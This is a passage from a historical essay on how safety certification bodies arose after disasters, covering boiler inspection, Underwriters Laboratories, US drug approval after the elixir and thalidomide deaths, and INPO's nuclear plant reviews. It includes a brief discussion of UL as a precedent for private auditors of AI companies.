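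ASME could write a code but could not enforce it, so Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to do that. The National Board dates its founding to 2 December 1919. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* gives February of that year, but by the Board's account Myers began planning only in June. The Board wanted inspectors everywhere to have the same qualifications, so that a boiler with one stamp could be sold in any member state. It issued its first commissions to inspectors in 1921. Today 49 of the 50 states have written parts of the ASME code into law.

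### How far copying explains Germany's speed

| Delay | Britain | Baden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | 45 to 55 years, from 1800–09 to January 1855 | Unknown | 50 years, from the steamboat *Washington* in 1816 to 1866 |
| Trigger delay | About 4 years, from the Stockport inquest of 1851 to 1855 | 343 days, from 28 January 1865 to 6 January 1866 | 14 months, from April 1865 to June 1866 |
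| Building time | At least 35 years, or 46 if it ended in 1901 | 8 years 2 months, from 1866 to March 1874 | 41 years in Massachusetts, from 1866 to 1907, and probably longer nationally |

Some of these entries are weak. No single disaster clearly led to the Manchester association, although Fairbairn first proposed such an association at the Stockport inquest. The *Sultana* is a doubtful trigger because the Hartford club had worked out its plan years earlier. The American first-harm delay starts with a steamboat because the first death from an American factory boiler is hard to date.

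Baden's working date depends on what counts as a written standard. If the imperial rules of 1871 on how builders equipped and pressure-tested boilers are enough, the date is 1874. But according to Meile der Innovationen, German engineers had no binding principles for testing boiler materials until the summer of 1881. If the standard must also cover materials testing, the building time was about 15 years.

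Germany's delay was about three years shorter than Britain's when both are measured from the trigger disaster. The figures of under a year for Germany and half a century for Britain have different starting points, because the German one counts from a trigger disaster and the British one from the first recorded deaths. Germans had also known about the danger for decades, since Prussia had issued its order on boilers 35 years before the Mannheim society existed.

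Copying could explain much of those three years. Fairbairn had to invent his association and persuade manufacturers that it would work, while the founders in Mannheim could study one that had been running for 11 years. They also had their government's support, and Prussia's inspectors showed them what the state might impose if they did nothing. It is hard to say how much each mattered. But copying cannot explain the 40 years or more before Fairbairn proposed his association in Britain.

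Baden copied an existing model, but its voluntary society attracted too few members for wide coverage, as Manchester's had. Baden's building time was shorter because its government pressed owners to join, then made inspection compulsory and let the society carry it out. In 1864 Fairbairn had offered the British government a similar arrangement, with his association inspecting boilers in return for public money. The Home Office showed some interest but let the offer lapse. In 1872 the Deutsche Illustrirte Gewerbe-Zeitung, a German trade paper, reported Fairbairn's view that the state should ensure regular inspections but leave them to third parties under its control, a system Baden had by 1874.

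## Electrical equipment and Underwriters Laboratories

American fire insurers had less choice about electricity than the Hartford company had about boilers, because they already covered thousands of buildings when the owners began to put in electric lights. From 1881 they wrote rules for wiring, and in 1894 some of these insurers, also called underwriters, paid for a small laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

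### Fires in the mills

Cleveland lit a public square with electric lamps in April 1879, and Thomas Edison made his first successful light bulb the same year. In a letter of 6 May 1881, Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes the letter and adds that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of 1881. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports what are probably the same fires, in 23 of 65 New England mills insured by one group of companies.

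Despite Edison's assurances, the insurers adopted five rules on 19 October 1881, which survive in the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. Wires had to have two coats of insulation and 50% more conductivity than the lamps needed, which kept them from overheating. Arc lamps, which pass a current between two carbon rods to make light, had to have a glass globe closed at the bottom to catch sparks. Anyone who wanted electric lights had to apply for permission and send in at least three feet of the wire, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, adopted the rules in 1882, according to a 1950 history by one of its officials, reprinted in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999).

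Insurers took a few months to respond to electrical fires, while Congress took 22 years to respond to steamboat explosions. A fire insurer paid for small fires that would never have caused a public outcry, and could see the losses add up across its policies. It could then charge more to cover a building with electric lights, or refuse to cover it, without waiting for a law.

But the rules called for "approved" materials without naming a test the materials had to pass. Local inspectors decided for themselves what to approve, and by 1896 the country had five conflicting electrical codes.

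### Merrill and the Chicago fair

William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they refused.

In 1892, insurers in Chicago considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893, which was to have more than 100,000 electric bulbs in buildings faced with plaster and jute. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the threat led the fair's director to strengthen the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. The insurers brought Merrill from Boston to check the wiring and wrote the policies partly because of what he found.

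Earley writes that the jute front of the fair's electrical building often caught fire, while UL Research Institutes' *Our History* states that the fair had no major electrical fire. Both may be right if the fires were small. The worst fire during the fair killed 12 firemen in a cold-storage building, and investigators blamed a badly designed smokestack.

After the fair Merrill set up a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with funding from two regional insurers' organisations and $350 worth of equipment. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but absorbed moisture, which made it useless as electrical insulation. In 1895 his staff did 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board of Fire Underwriters began to contribute, and in November 1901 the laboratory became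 a corporation under its present name.

No single disaster led to the founding of Underwriters Laboratories. The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago gave William Merrill the opportunity to start it, but insurers had already been worrying about electrical fires for more than a decade. They may have waited so long for a laboratory because their own inspectors could already reject bad wiring. Disagreement among experts seems to have changed their minds about central testing. When engineers in Boston, Atlanta and Chicago tested generators for acetylene, a new lighting gas, their reports conflicted, and the insurers moved all the testing to Chicago.

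In December 1903, a stage light at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre short-circuited and ignited a curtain, starting a fire that killed 602 people. The theatre's fire extinguishers, cheap tubes of baking soda, did not work. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, the disaster helped inspire the UL label. Merrill introduced the label in 1906, 12 years after the laboratory began testing, so that buyers could recognise equipment that had passed.

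### How a product won the label

The process began with a written standard. In March 1896, 23 people from insurers, electrical manufacturers, telegraph companies and engineering societies met in New York to replace the five codes with one. They sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers in the United States and Europe. The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which gave inspectors definite limits to check. For example, it limited the thinnest rubber-covered wire generally allowed indoors to 12 amperes.

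The insurers did not want the strictest possible rules. A speaker at the 1896 meeting warned that if high standards discouraged people from building shops and installing wires, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums". The Code was therefore a compromise between safety and cost. It mainly covered how to install equipment, and UL developed detailed standards for the equipment itself.

A manufacturer who wanted the label sent UL a description of the product and some samples. Engineers then tried to make the samples fail, for instance by operating a batch of switches 6,000 times. In 1916 the average test took a month and about half the products passed. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, had to approve the engineers' findings.

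Before issuing any labels, UL sent an engineer to the factory and wrote a handbook of checks for the local inspector. The inspector examined the first batch against the handbook and came back regularly, sometimes unannounced. The manufacturer could not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting UL.

Merrill thought these visits mattered more than the original test. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill called it a "fallacy" to judge everything a factory made later by a test of a sample. Competition pushed manufacturers to cut quality once the test was over. By 1914, UL did 60% of its work outside its laboratories.

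*A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) describes a manufacturer with labelled products from 12 plants who believed that his own rules were stricter than UL's and that its inspectors were superfluous. The UL inspectors found that some plants were ignoring his test methods and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. He needed three years to fix all the problems. Brearley wrote with UL's help and UL owned the copyright, so he had reason to pick flattering stories, but this one illustrates how first-party checking can fail without the owner knowing.

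### From voluntary mark to requirement

UL could not ban anything, and as late as 1928 one of its officials told a group of political scientists that its findings had no legal authority. But its label became hard to do without because others began to insist on it.

Insurers were the first to approve electrical equipment. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' 1897 *National Electrical Code* required "approved" fuses, wire coverings and other parts, and it often left the decision to the local inspection department. Most inspectors then worked for the insurance industry. In 1899 a supplement to the Code listed approved fittings, so that electricians would know in advance what the insurers would accept. The same year the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, advised owners to add clauses to every electrical contract requiring the work to follow the Code and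 the fittings to come from the approved list.

The Code has no legal force on its own, but cities and other local governments across the country then adopted it. Where they did, electrical work had to meet a rule that insurers had helped write in order to pass an official inspection, so electricians had little reason to risk using an unlisted part.

Dealers also came to want the listing. At an auction in Brooklyn in 1922, an auctioneer wrongly told about fifty electrical dealers that a case of receptacles was approved, and the receptacles sold for $10 a hundred. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best bid was $4.

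Some manufacturers fought the label. The makers of rubber-covered wire argued with UL for five years before they agreed to factory inspections and labels. A fire-hose manufacturer sued the National Board of Fire Underwriters in December 1911, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade. The board's president described both disputes in a 1912 address, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011). The lawsuit showed a weakness of private certification, which is that when insurers agree on what to accept, a manufacturer they shut out can accuse them of conspiring against it.

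Merrill feared that even the start of an antitrust case would do millions of dollars of damage to UL's reputation. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' association, and he asked to change the wording on its stationery from "under the direction of" the association to "established by" it.

Federal law came much later. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use tested equipment for many electrical jobs. Since 1988 it has run a programme that recognises private laboratories, including UL, to do the testing. Testing of household goods still depends mostly on local codes, insurers and retailers.

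### When UL began to work

| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | New England mill fires, 1881 | First test report, 24 March 1894 | About 13 years |
| Trigger delay | No trigger disaster | First test report, 24 March 1894 | Not measurable |
| Building time | First test report, 24 March 1894 | Most of the industry covered, about 1914 | About 20 years |

UL met the requirement for a written standard by 1897, when rejection by an insurer's inspector was already costly. Broad coverage took the longest to achieve. By May 1912 all makers of rubber-covered wire had accepted labelling, and insurers regarded wire covering as one of the most important causes of electrical fires. Two years later Merrill reported that UL inspected about 1,000 factories in about 100 industries. Manufacturers had used 40 million labels in the previous year, up from 30 million the year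 before that.

These figures make 1914 a reasonable estimate, but they don't prove that UL covered more than half of all electrical goods, because they leave out goods without labels. They also include non-electrical products such as fire doors and hoses. Manufacturers used 50 million labels in all of 1915 and 50 million a month in 1922, so coverage may have passed half only around 1920. The building time would then be about 26 years.

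The starting point is also debatable, because the 23 mill fires may not all have been serious, though they did worry the companies that paid for them. New York's insurers were already checking wiring against written rules in 1881, and counting them would cut the first-harm delay to months. They are not counted here because they judged installations in one city, while UL judged products sold nationwide.

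### What the history of UL proves

People who want private organisations to check AI companies now often cite UL as an example. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, summarises their case before arguing against it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the policy writer Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom favour private verifiers that compete for business under a government licence. They argue that legislators understand the technology less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with it. When critics object that a verifier will be lenient with the companies that pay it, supporters point to UL, which manufacturers pay and the public trusts.

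UL's early record gives them some support. It was a private body with no legal powers, yet it persuaded thousands of factories to admit its inspectors. It rejected about half of the products it tested and charged manufacturers whether or not their products passed. According to Brearley, one manufacturer gave four engineers watches worth $1,000 each after his device passed, and Merrill made him take them back.

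Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money if it passed a dangerous product. Weil argues that UL still works today because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also treats the insurers' founding of UL as a precedent, in its case for AI insurance.

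According to the 1912 address, insurers had paid for UL's buildings, but manufacturers were already paying the operating costs of testing their products. This complicates the contrast between insurers who paid then and manufacturers who pay now. Insurers also stayed involved after the finances separated in 1917, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. A likely reason manufacturers' fees did not ruin UL in those years is that the insurers who relied on its reports also helped to run it. That supports Weil's main point that somebody with money at stake has to care whether the checker is right.

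Weil's explanation of why UL works today is less convincing, because consumer demand is probably only part of what keeps the tests strict. An electrical fire can harm neighbours and tenants who did not choose the wiring. Fire insurers had a reason to care about these people, since they often insured the neighbouring buildings too. Building codes also protect them, whatever the buyer wants.

Asbestos shows a limit of relying on insurers to fund safety testing. According to Underwriters Laboratories, the work of UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. It resisted fire, which fire insurers paid for, but its fibres later proved deadly when inhaled. Few people understood that danger when UL began testing, so a different funder might have missed it too, but fire insurers had little financial reason to look for it.

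Both sides also assume that UL made electricity safer, which is likely but hard to measure. Brearley claimed that its work saved thousands of lives a year but gave no calculation. American fire losses were nearly $500 million in 1921, when labels were already common, though that total includes fires of every kind. Langlois and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of steamboat inspection, but nobody has separated the effect of UL's label from that of better wiring and better fire brigades.

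UL's incentives have changed again since then. On 1 January 2012 it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company with a nonprofit parent. That company, now called UL Solutions, sold shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, so it has outside shareholders who gain when it wins more clients. It also competes with other laboratories that OSHA recognises, which lets manufacturers shop around in the way McAllister warned about. OSHA can withdraw its recognition from a laboratory that does poor work, which was not a check in Merrill's time.

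## Medicines and the agencies that approve them

Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories because bad wiring cost them money. Medicines had no similar backer, and the US government did most of the outside checking, which it built up in stages between 1902 and 1962. Congress began with vaccines and antitoxins. It then let government chemists test other drugs already on sale, later required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, and finally required them to show that it worked.

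### Antitoxin from a sick horse

In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria with antitoxin. Manufacturers injected horses with diphtheria toxin, drew blood once the animals had produced antibodies, and sold the serum for injection into patients. Any infection in the horse could pass to the patient.

Specialists saw the danger early. In November 1894 the bacteriologist Robert Koch called a meeting of Prussia's board of health, which decided to test all serum for purity and strength before anyone there could use it. *The Diphtheria Cure*, a medical journal's report from March 1895, describes the meeting and the views of Joseph Kinyoun, an American public health official who was following events in Berlin. Kinyoun expected American businesses to start selling worthless serum within a year and wanted "disinterested parties" to test it. Prussia had acted without waiting for a disaster, but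 Congress did not pass a law on serum for more than seven years.

The city of St. Louis made its own diphtheria antitoxin. On 30 September 1901 its bacteriologist drew blood from a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim, and two days later the horse fell ill with tetanus. The city killed the horse and ordered the serum destroyed. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) reports that investigators concluded two officials had let some of it go out anyway. Thirteen children died of tetanus. *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO* (US Deadly Events) dates their deaths between 19 October and 7 November. Nobody outside the city government was in a position to catch the mistake. Soon afterwards nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

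The deaths also frightened manufacturers. In a letter of 5 December, printed as *Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus* (1902), the Detroit manufacturer gave doctors its "positive assurance" that none of the recent deaths had followed the use of its vaccine, a claim they could not easily check. Four days later a speaker at the *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902) called the loss of trust in vaccination and antitoxin worse than the deaths, because it would put parents off treatments that saved far more children. An official licence offered careful companies something more convincing than their own word, which may help explain why the law that followed caused so little controversy.

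The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed the bill, the District's commissioners steered it through Congress, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July 1902 without publicity. The law (U.S. Congress, 1902) banned interstate sale of any vaccine, serum or antitoxin from an establishment without a federal licence. The surgeons general of the Army, the Navy and the Marine Hospital Service wrote the rules. Treasury officers could enter a plant at any reasonable hour, and the Treasury could suspend or revoke its licence. Anyone who broke the law faced a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both.

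The first regulations took effect on 21 August 1903. They required yearly licences, inspections and a qualified scientist to supervise production, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* records that four firms went out of business after the Act. The system had written rules, covered the whole interstate trade and could close a plant, so it was working less than 14 months after its founding.

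Licensing could still fail badly. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a licensed manufacturer, released two batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus, and more than 260 people contracted polio.

### The doctors' own council

The 1902 law did not cover most medicines, which were neither vaccines nor antitoxins. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the national doctors' organisation, set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine the branded medicines that companies promoted to doctors. The council advised the editor of the AMA's journal on which advertisements to accept. A laboratory compared products' contents with their manufacturers' claims, and a yearly book listed the products that passed.

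*The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines* reprints the council's rules for admission to that book, the first of which concerned a product's composition. The only real penalty for failing the rules was that the AMA refused to advertise the product, so a company that didn't need to advertise in the AMA's journal could ignore the council. The council did not cover medicines sold directly to the public. A separate AMA bureau investigated those and publicised its findings.

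In *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, the AMA's editor, Fishbein, insisted that no manufacturer could pay "one cent" towards the examination of its product. The money came from the AMA's publications. *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, a later critique by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, argues that the AMA earned lucrative advertising revenue in exchange for its endorsement. Both accounts can be right, because the examination was free but the journal that paid for it sold space to the companies that passed. This gave the AMA a reason to be lenient, though a weaker one than a fee for each certificate would have given it.

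### What the 1906 Act left out

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 put government chemists in charge of checking ordinary drugs. According to Junod's 2018 address, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, their chief, Harvey Wiley, expected them to test products and explain any violations to the companies, which would then comply. Wiley's bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

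The Act banned drugs that were adulterated or misbranded, which meant roughly that a drug had to be what its label said it was. The FDA could not stop the sale of a medicine, however lethal, if it met its own stated strength and carried no false label. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the Act's replacement, gives the fullest account of this gap. Even when a product did break the law, the agency could only ask a court to seize it or prosecute the seller after it had reached the shops.

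False promises of a cure were also hard to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act did not cover them. Congress banned them the next year, but the government had to prove fraud, so a seller who believed in a useless remedy did not break the law. The producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that diabetics took in place of insulin, stood trial and won. The FDA spent ten years and $75,000 removing fraudulent claims about tuberculosis from the label of a product that was originally a horse liniment.

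### Five years in Congress

In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture in the new Roosevelt administration, had a group of FDA officials and outside lawyers draft a new law. Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor, introduced it on 12 June 1933 and later admitted he had not read all of it.

Several industries opposed parts of the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a misbranded product in many places at once. Apple growers objected to binding limits on lead and arsenic left by insecticide sprays. Publishers feared losing advertising income, which Cavers gives as the main reason the press wrote so little about the bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied against sharing that job with the FDA. A compromise would have given the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health, but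 the House rejected it by 190 to 70 in June 1936, and the bill did not pass in that Congress. The Senate passed a new version on 9 March 1937, but the House had not acted on it by the autumn.

Until then, the main bill would not have required drugs to be approved before sale. The drafters' task was to strengthen the FDA's enforcement powers. Cavers thought that a licensing system would have protected consumers much better but that Congress would never have accepted one, and he doubted that the science was ready.

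### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Massengill's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not toxicity. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Watkins would have learned this from a few animal tests or a search of the medical journals, but the law required neither (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

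The company began shipping on 4 September. The medicine tasted of raspberries and saccharin, and its label named no ingredient except sulfanilamide, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the AMA. The AMA had to ask Massengill what was in the product, so the AMA's council had evidently never examined it. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York.

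By then Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a stronger message and put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. A salesman in Texas told them where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina said that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, when four of his patients had. An inspector heard in town that the doctor's account was wrong, and the sister of a dead mill worker took him to the grave, where the family had left the man's medicines, as was the custom. They included a bottle with the doctor's label and an ounce of the elixir.

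The searchers recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk most of the rest, and 71 adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many of the children had been given the drug only for sore throats. The victims were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks, and doctors had no treatment for them.

The FDA could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an elixir. An elixir is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. The company's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Watkins killed himself. The company paid $26,100 in fines for misbranding (MDDUS, in *Drugs that will take little lives*).

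### Did the deaths cause the law?

Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, and the usual story is that the elixir produced it. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, place that story within a wider "tragedy narrative" common among scholars of regulation, in which a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond with a law. This narrative competes with capture theory, the view that regulation serves the industries under it. The 1938 Act is a hard case for the tragedy narrative because the bill predated the deaths. They might have caused the law or changed one that was already on its way.

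The bill was already more than four years old when Massengill shipped its first bottle of the elixir, and the Senate had passed it twice, in 1935 and 1937. Cavers thought the bill's opponents expected some law to pass and were fighting to weaken it. Public outrage over the elixir did not lead to much interest in the bill. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, in April 1935. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

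Cavers helped write the bill and admitted he was biased, but he credited the disaster with the most important part of the Act. He thought the deaths could well have happened even under the bill's earlier versions, which would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug more easily, but only once it was on sale. Within weeks of the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep a new drug off the market until the agriculture secretary had found it "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman wrote a fuller version, which went into the main bill in 1938.

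The section Congress enacted required a manufacturer to send the government its safety studies, the drug's full composition, a description of how it made the drug, and the proposed label. The secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. If he did not act within 60 days, which he could extend to 180, the manufacturer could sell the drug. The section took effect on the day the Act was signed, but most of the Act took effect a year later.

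It is harder to say whether the deaths brought the vote forward. The House took almost eight months after the first reports to pass the bill. In March 1938 Congress passed a separate law that left advertising to the FTC, settling the dispute that had killed the bill in 1936. The last big fight was about apple growers, not medicines. Congress might well have passed a food and drug law around 1938 even without the deaths, but it probably would not have included a check on new drugs before sale, which the drafters had thought unattainable in 1933. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act* adds that the FDA had surveyed manufacturers of sulfanilamide in the summer of 1937 and drafted a plan to regulate it, so some officials were already thinking about tighter control, though the plan covered only that drug.

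### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

A safety review before sale could not reveal every harmful effect. In 1952 the FDA found that chloramphenicol, a common antibiotic, had caused nearly 180 cases of often fatal blood disease. Two years later it enlisted hospital pharmacists and records staff in a voluntary scheme to report bad reactions, according to its chronology, *Time Line*.

The 1938 Act also did not require new drugs to be effective. By the early 1960s, Senator Estes Kefauver was pressing for a law that would, mainly because of cost. According to Peltzman (1973), a major theme of his committee's hearings was that companies were selling new drugs of doubtful benefit at unusually high prices.

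Then news arrived that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia when pregnant women took it. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety. The 1938 Act had let her keep the drug off the market, but it hadn't stopped the company from giving it to American doctors for supposed trials. *New Rules for New Drugs*, a history of the approval system, describes these trials as closer to marketing than to research, with records so poor that nobody knew how many people had taken the drug.

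Kefauver used the episode to make his case, and both houses passed the Drug Amendments of 1962 unanimously. Manufacturers now had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval, whereas before they could treat the lack of a response as approval. They also had to prove that their drugs were effective. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the main changes concerned effectiveness, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. This is probably because the bill before Congress was about effectiveness.

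Britain and West Germany responded to thalidomide much more slowly than the United States. Its manufacturers withdrew it in both countries at the end of 1961. Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal powers, is usually dated to 1963, and the Medicines Act to 1968. West Germany's law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness is usually dated to 1976. The delay was therefore under a year in the United States, about two years for Britain's committee and seven for its statute, and about 15 years in West Germany, where the drug was invented.

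These figures make the American response look more impressive than it was, because in 1962 Congress was improving a system that had existed for 24 years, whereas Britain was building one almost from nothing. Still, the difference suggests that the amount of harm had little to do with how fast a country acted, since the country that thalidomide hurt least changed its law first. Regulating one kind of medicine early also did not guarantee that a country would regulate the rest early. Prussia decided to test serum in 1894, but West Germany did not pass a comparable law on ordinary drugs until 1976.

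### Which date is the founding of drug approval?

| Step | What the outsider checked | When | Disaster before it | Trigger delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 law | Plants making vaccines and antitoxins | Before sale | St. Louis, October 1901 | About 8 months |
| AMA council, 1905 | Contents and claims of drugs promoted to doctors | Before advertising | None | Not measurable |
| 1906 Act | Purity and labels | After sale | No single one | Not measurable |
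| 1938 Act | Safety of new drugs | Before sale | Elixir, reported 11 October 1937 | 257 days |
| 1962 amendments | Safety and effectiveness | Before sale | Thalidomide, withdrawn late 1961 | About 11 months |

The fairest founding date is 25 June 1938. After that date, no company could lawfully sell a new drug in interstate trade until a government scientist had had the chance to examine it and block its sale. The 1902 law had created a real certification body, but only for a small class of products. The FDA's history goes back to 1906, but that year's Act did not require anyone outside the company to approve a drug, whereas the steamboat law of 1838, though badly designed, made every owner get a certificate.

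By this count, the building time was close to zero. The Act covered every new drug, set out what an application had to show, and kept a drug off the market if its application was refused. The FDA could start at once because it already had chemists and inspectors. If 1906 is used as the founding date instead, the building time was 32 years, and the agency lacked the power it needed for most of that time.

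The working date could also be 1962. Cavers observed that a diabetic who took Banbar, a weed remedy, instead of insulin would die as surely as if it were poison. If the hazard includes useless medicines, the 1938 standard covered only part of it, and the building time was 24 years.

The first-harm delay has no exact starting point, because medicines were killing people long before anyone kept count. It was 36 years and 8 months measured from the deaths in St. Louis, but the true figure must be longer. The trigger delay of 257 days leaves out poisonings that led to no law. In 1937 the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, listed several, including deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, a drug that had gone on sale some years before the elixir and was still harming people.

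## Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island and chemical plants after Bhopal

Unlike medicine makers, which left outside checking mostly to governments, the nuclear and chemical industries each set up their own safety scheme after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Bhopal in 1984. Inspectors from other companies were soon visiting American nuclear plants. Chemical companies at first graded themselves, and their American trade association did not introduce outside certification until the 2000s.

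### An accident that killed nobody

On 28 March 1979 the cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made mistakes that worsened the failure, and part of a reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactors were licensed and inspected by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency usually dated to 1975. Nuclear power is therefore a rare case of a certification body existing before the first serious harm, and anything the industry added after 1979 was a second layer of oversight.

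President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Pate, in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, quotes its conclusion that obeying government rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry also had to set and enforce its own standards. In December 1979, about two months after the commission reported, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit organisation in Atlanta.

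The companies had started planning INPO before the commission issued its final report, although the commission often gets the credit. INPO's leaders told the NRC that the need for such a body had become clear in April and May 1979, and an NRC letter cites a 28 June press release about the planned institute. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* even puts INPO's incorporation before the final report.

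### How INPO inspects a plant

In 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's permanent staff, a third were on loan from power companies for a year and a half or two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and another week or two reviewing its findings. It watched operators deal with simulated problems and assessed both the plant's management and the state of its equipment. INPO then shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the plant they came from.

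The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site had a 4 was expected to explain the grade immediately. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

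Plant owners had a financial reason to care about the grades. They insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they owned, which charged less for sites with top grades. An owner that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had ever left. The owners also paid for INPO, which had a budget of $99 million in 2010, and each owner's share depended on how many reactors it had.

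### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's grades had much less influence in its early years. The best evidence is a confidential letter from January 1988 in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, reviewed its inspections of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, year by year. An executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it later became public under freedom-of-information law.

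INPO inspected Peach Bottom for the fourth time in December 1984 and warned the company's top executives that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5. Pate also complained that Peach Bottom had not trained its operators to avoid a control-rod error that had already happened at other plants. In October 1986 the grade improved to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses interviewed by the company described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another rating of 5.

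Peach Bottom had therefore kept running for more than a year after its first rating of 5. According to Pate, General Electric engineers finally alerted the NRC. The company running the plant had hired them to make the operators more professional, and they had first told its managers, without success.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It assembled a panel of industry executives, which criticised the company's recovery plan. Pate's letter to the company's board blamed senior management, and he asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs, and the rest of the industry learned that a bad INPO report could end a career.

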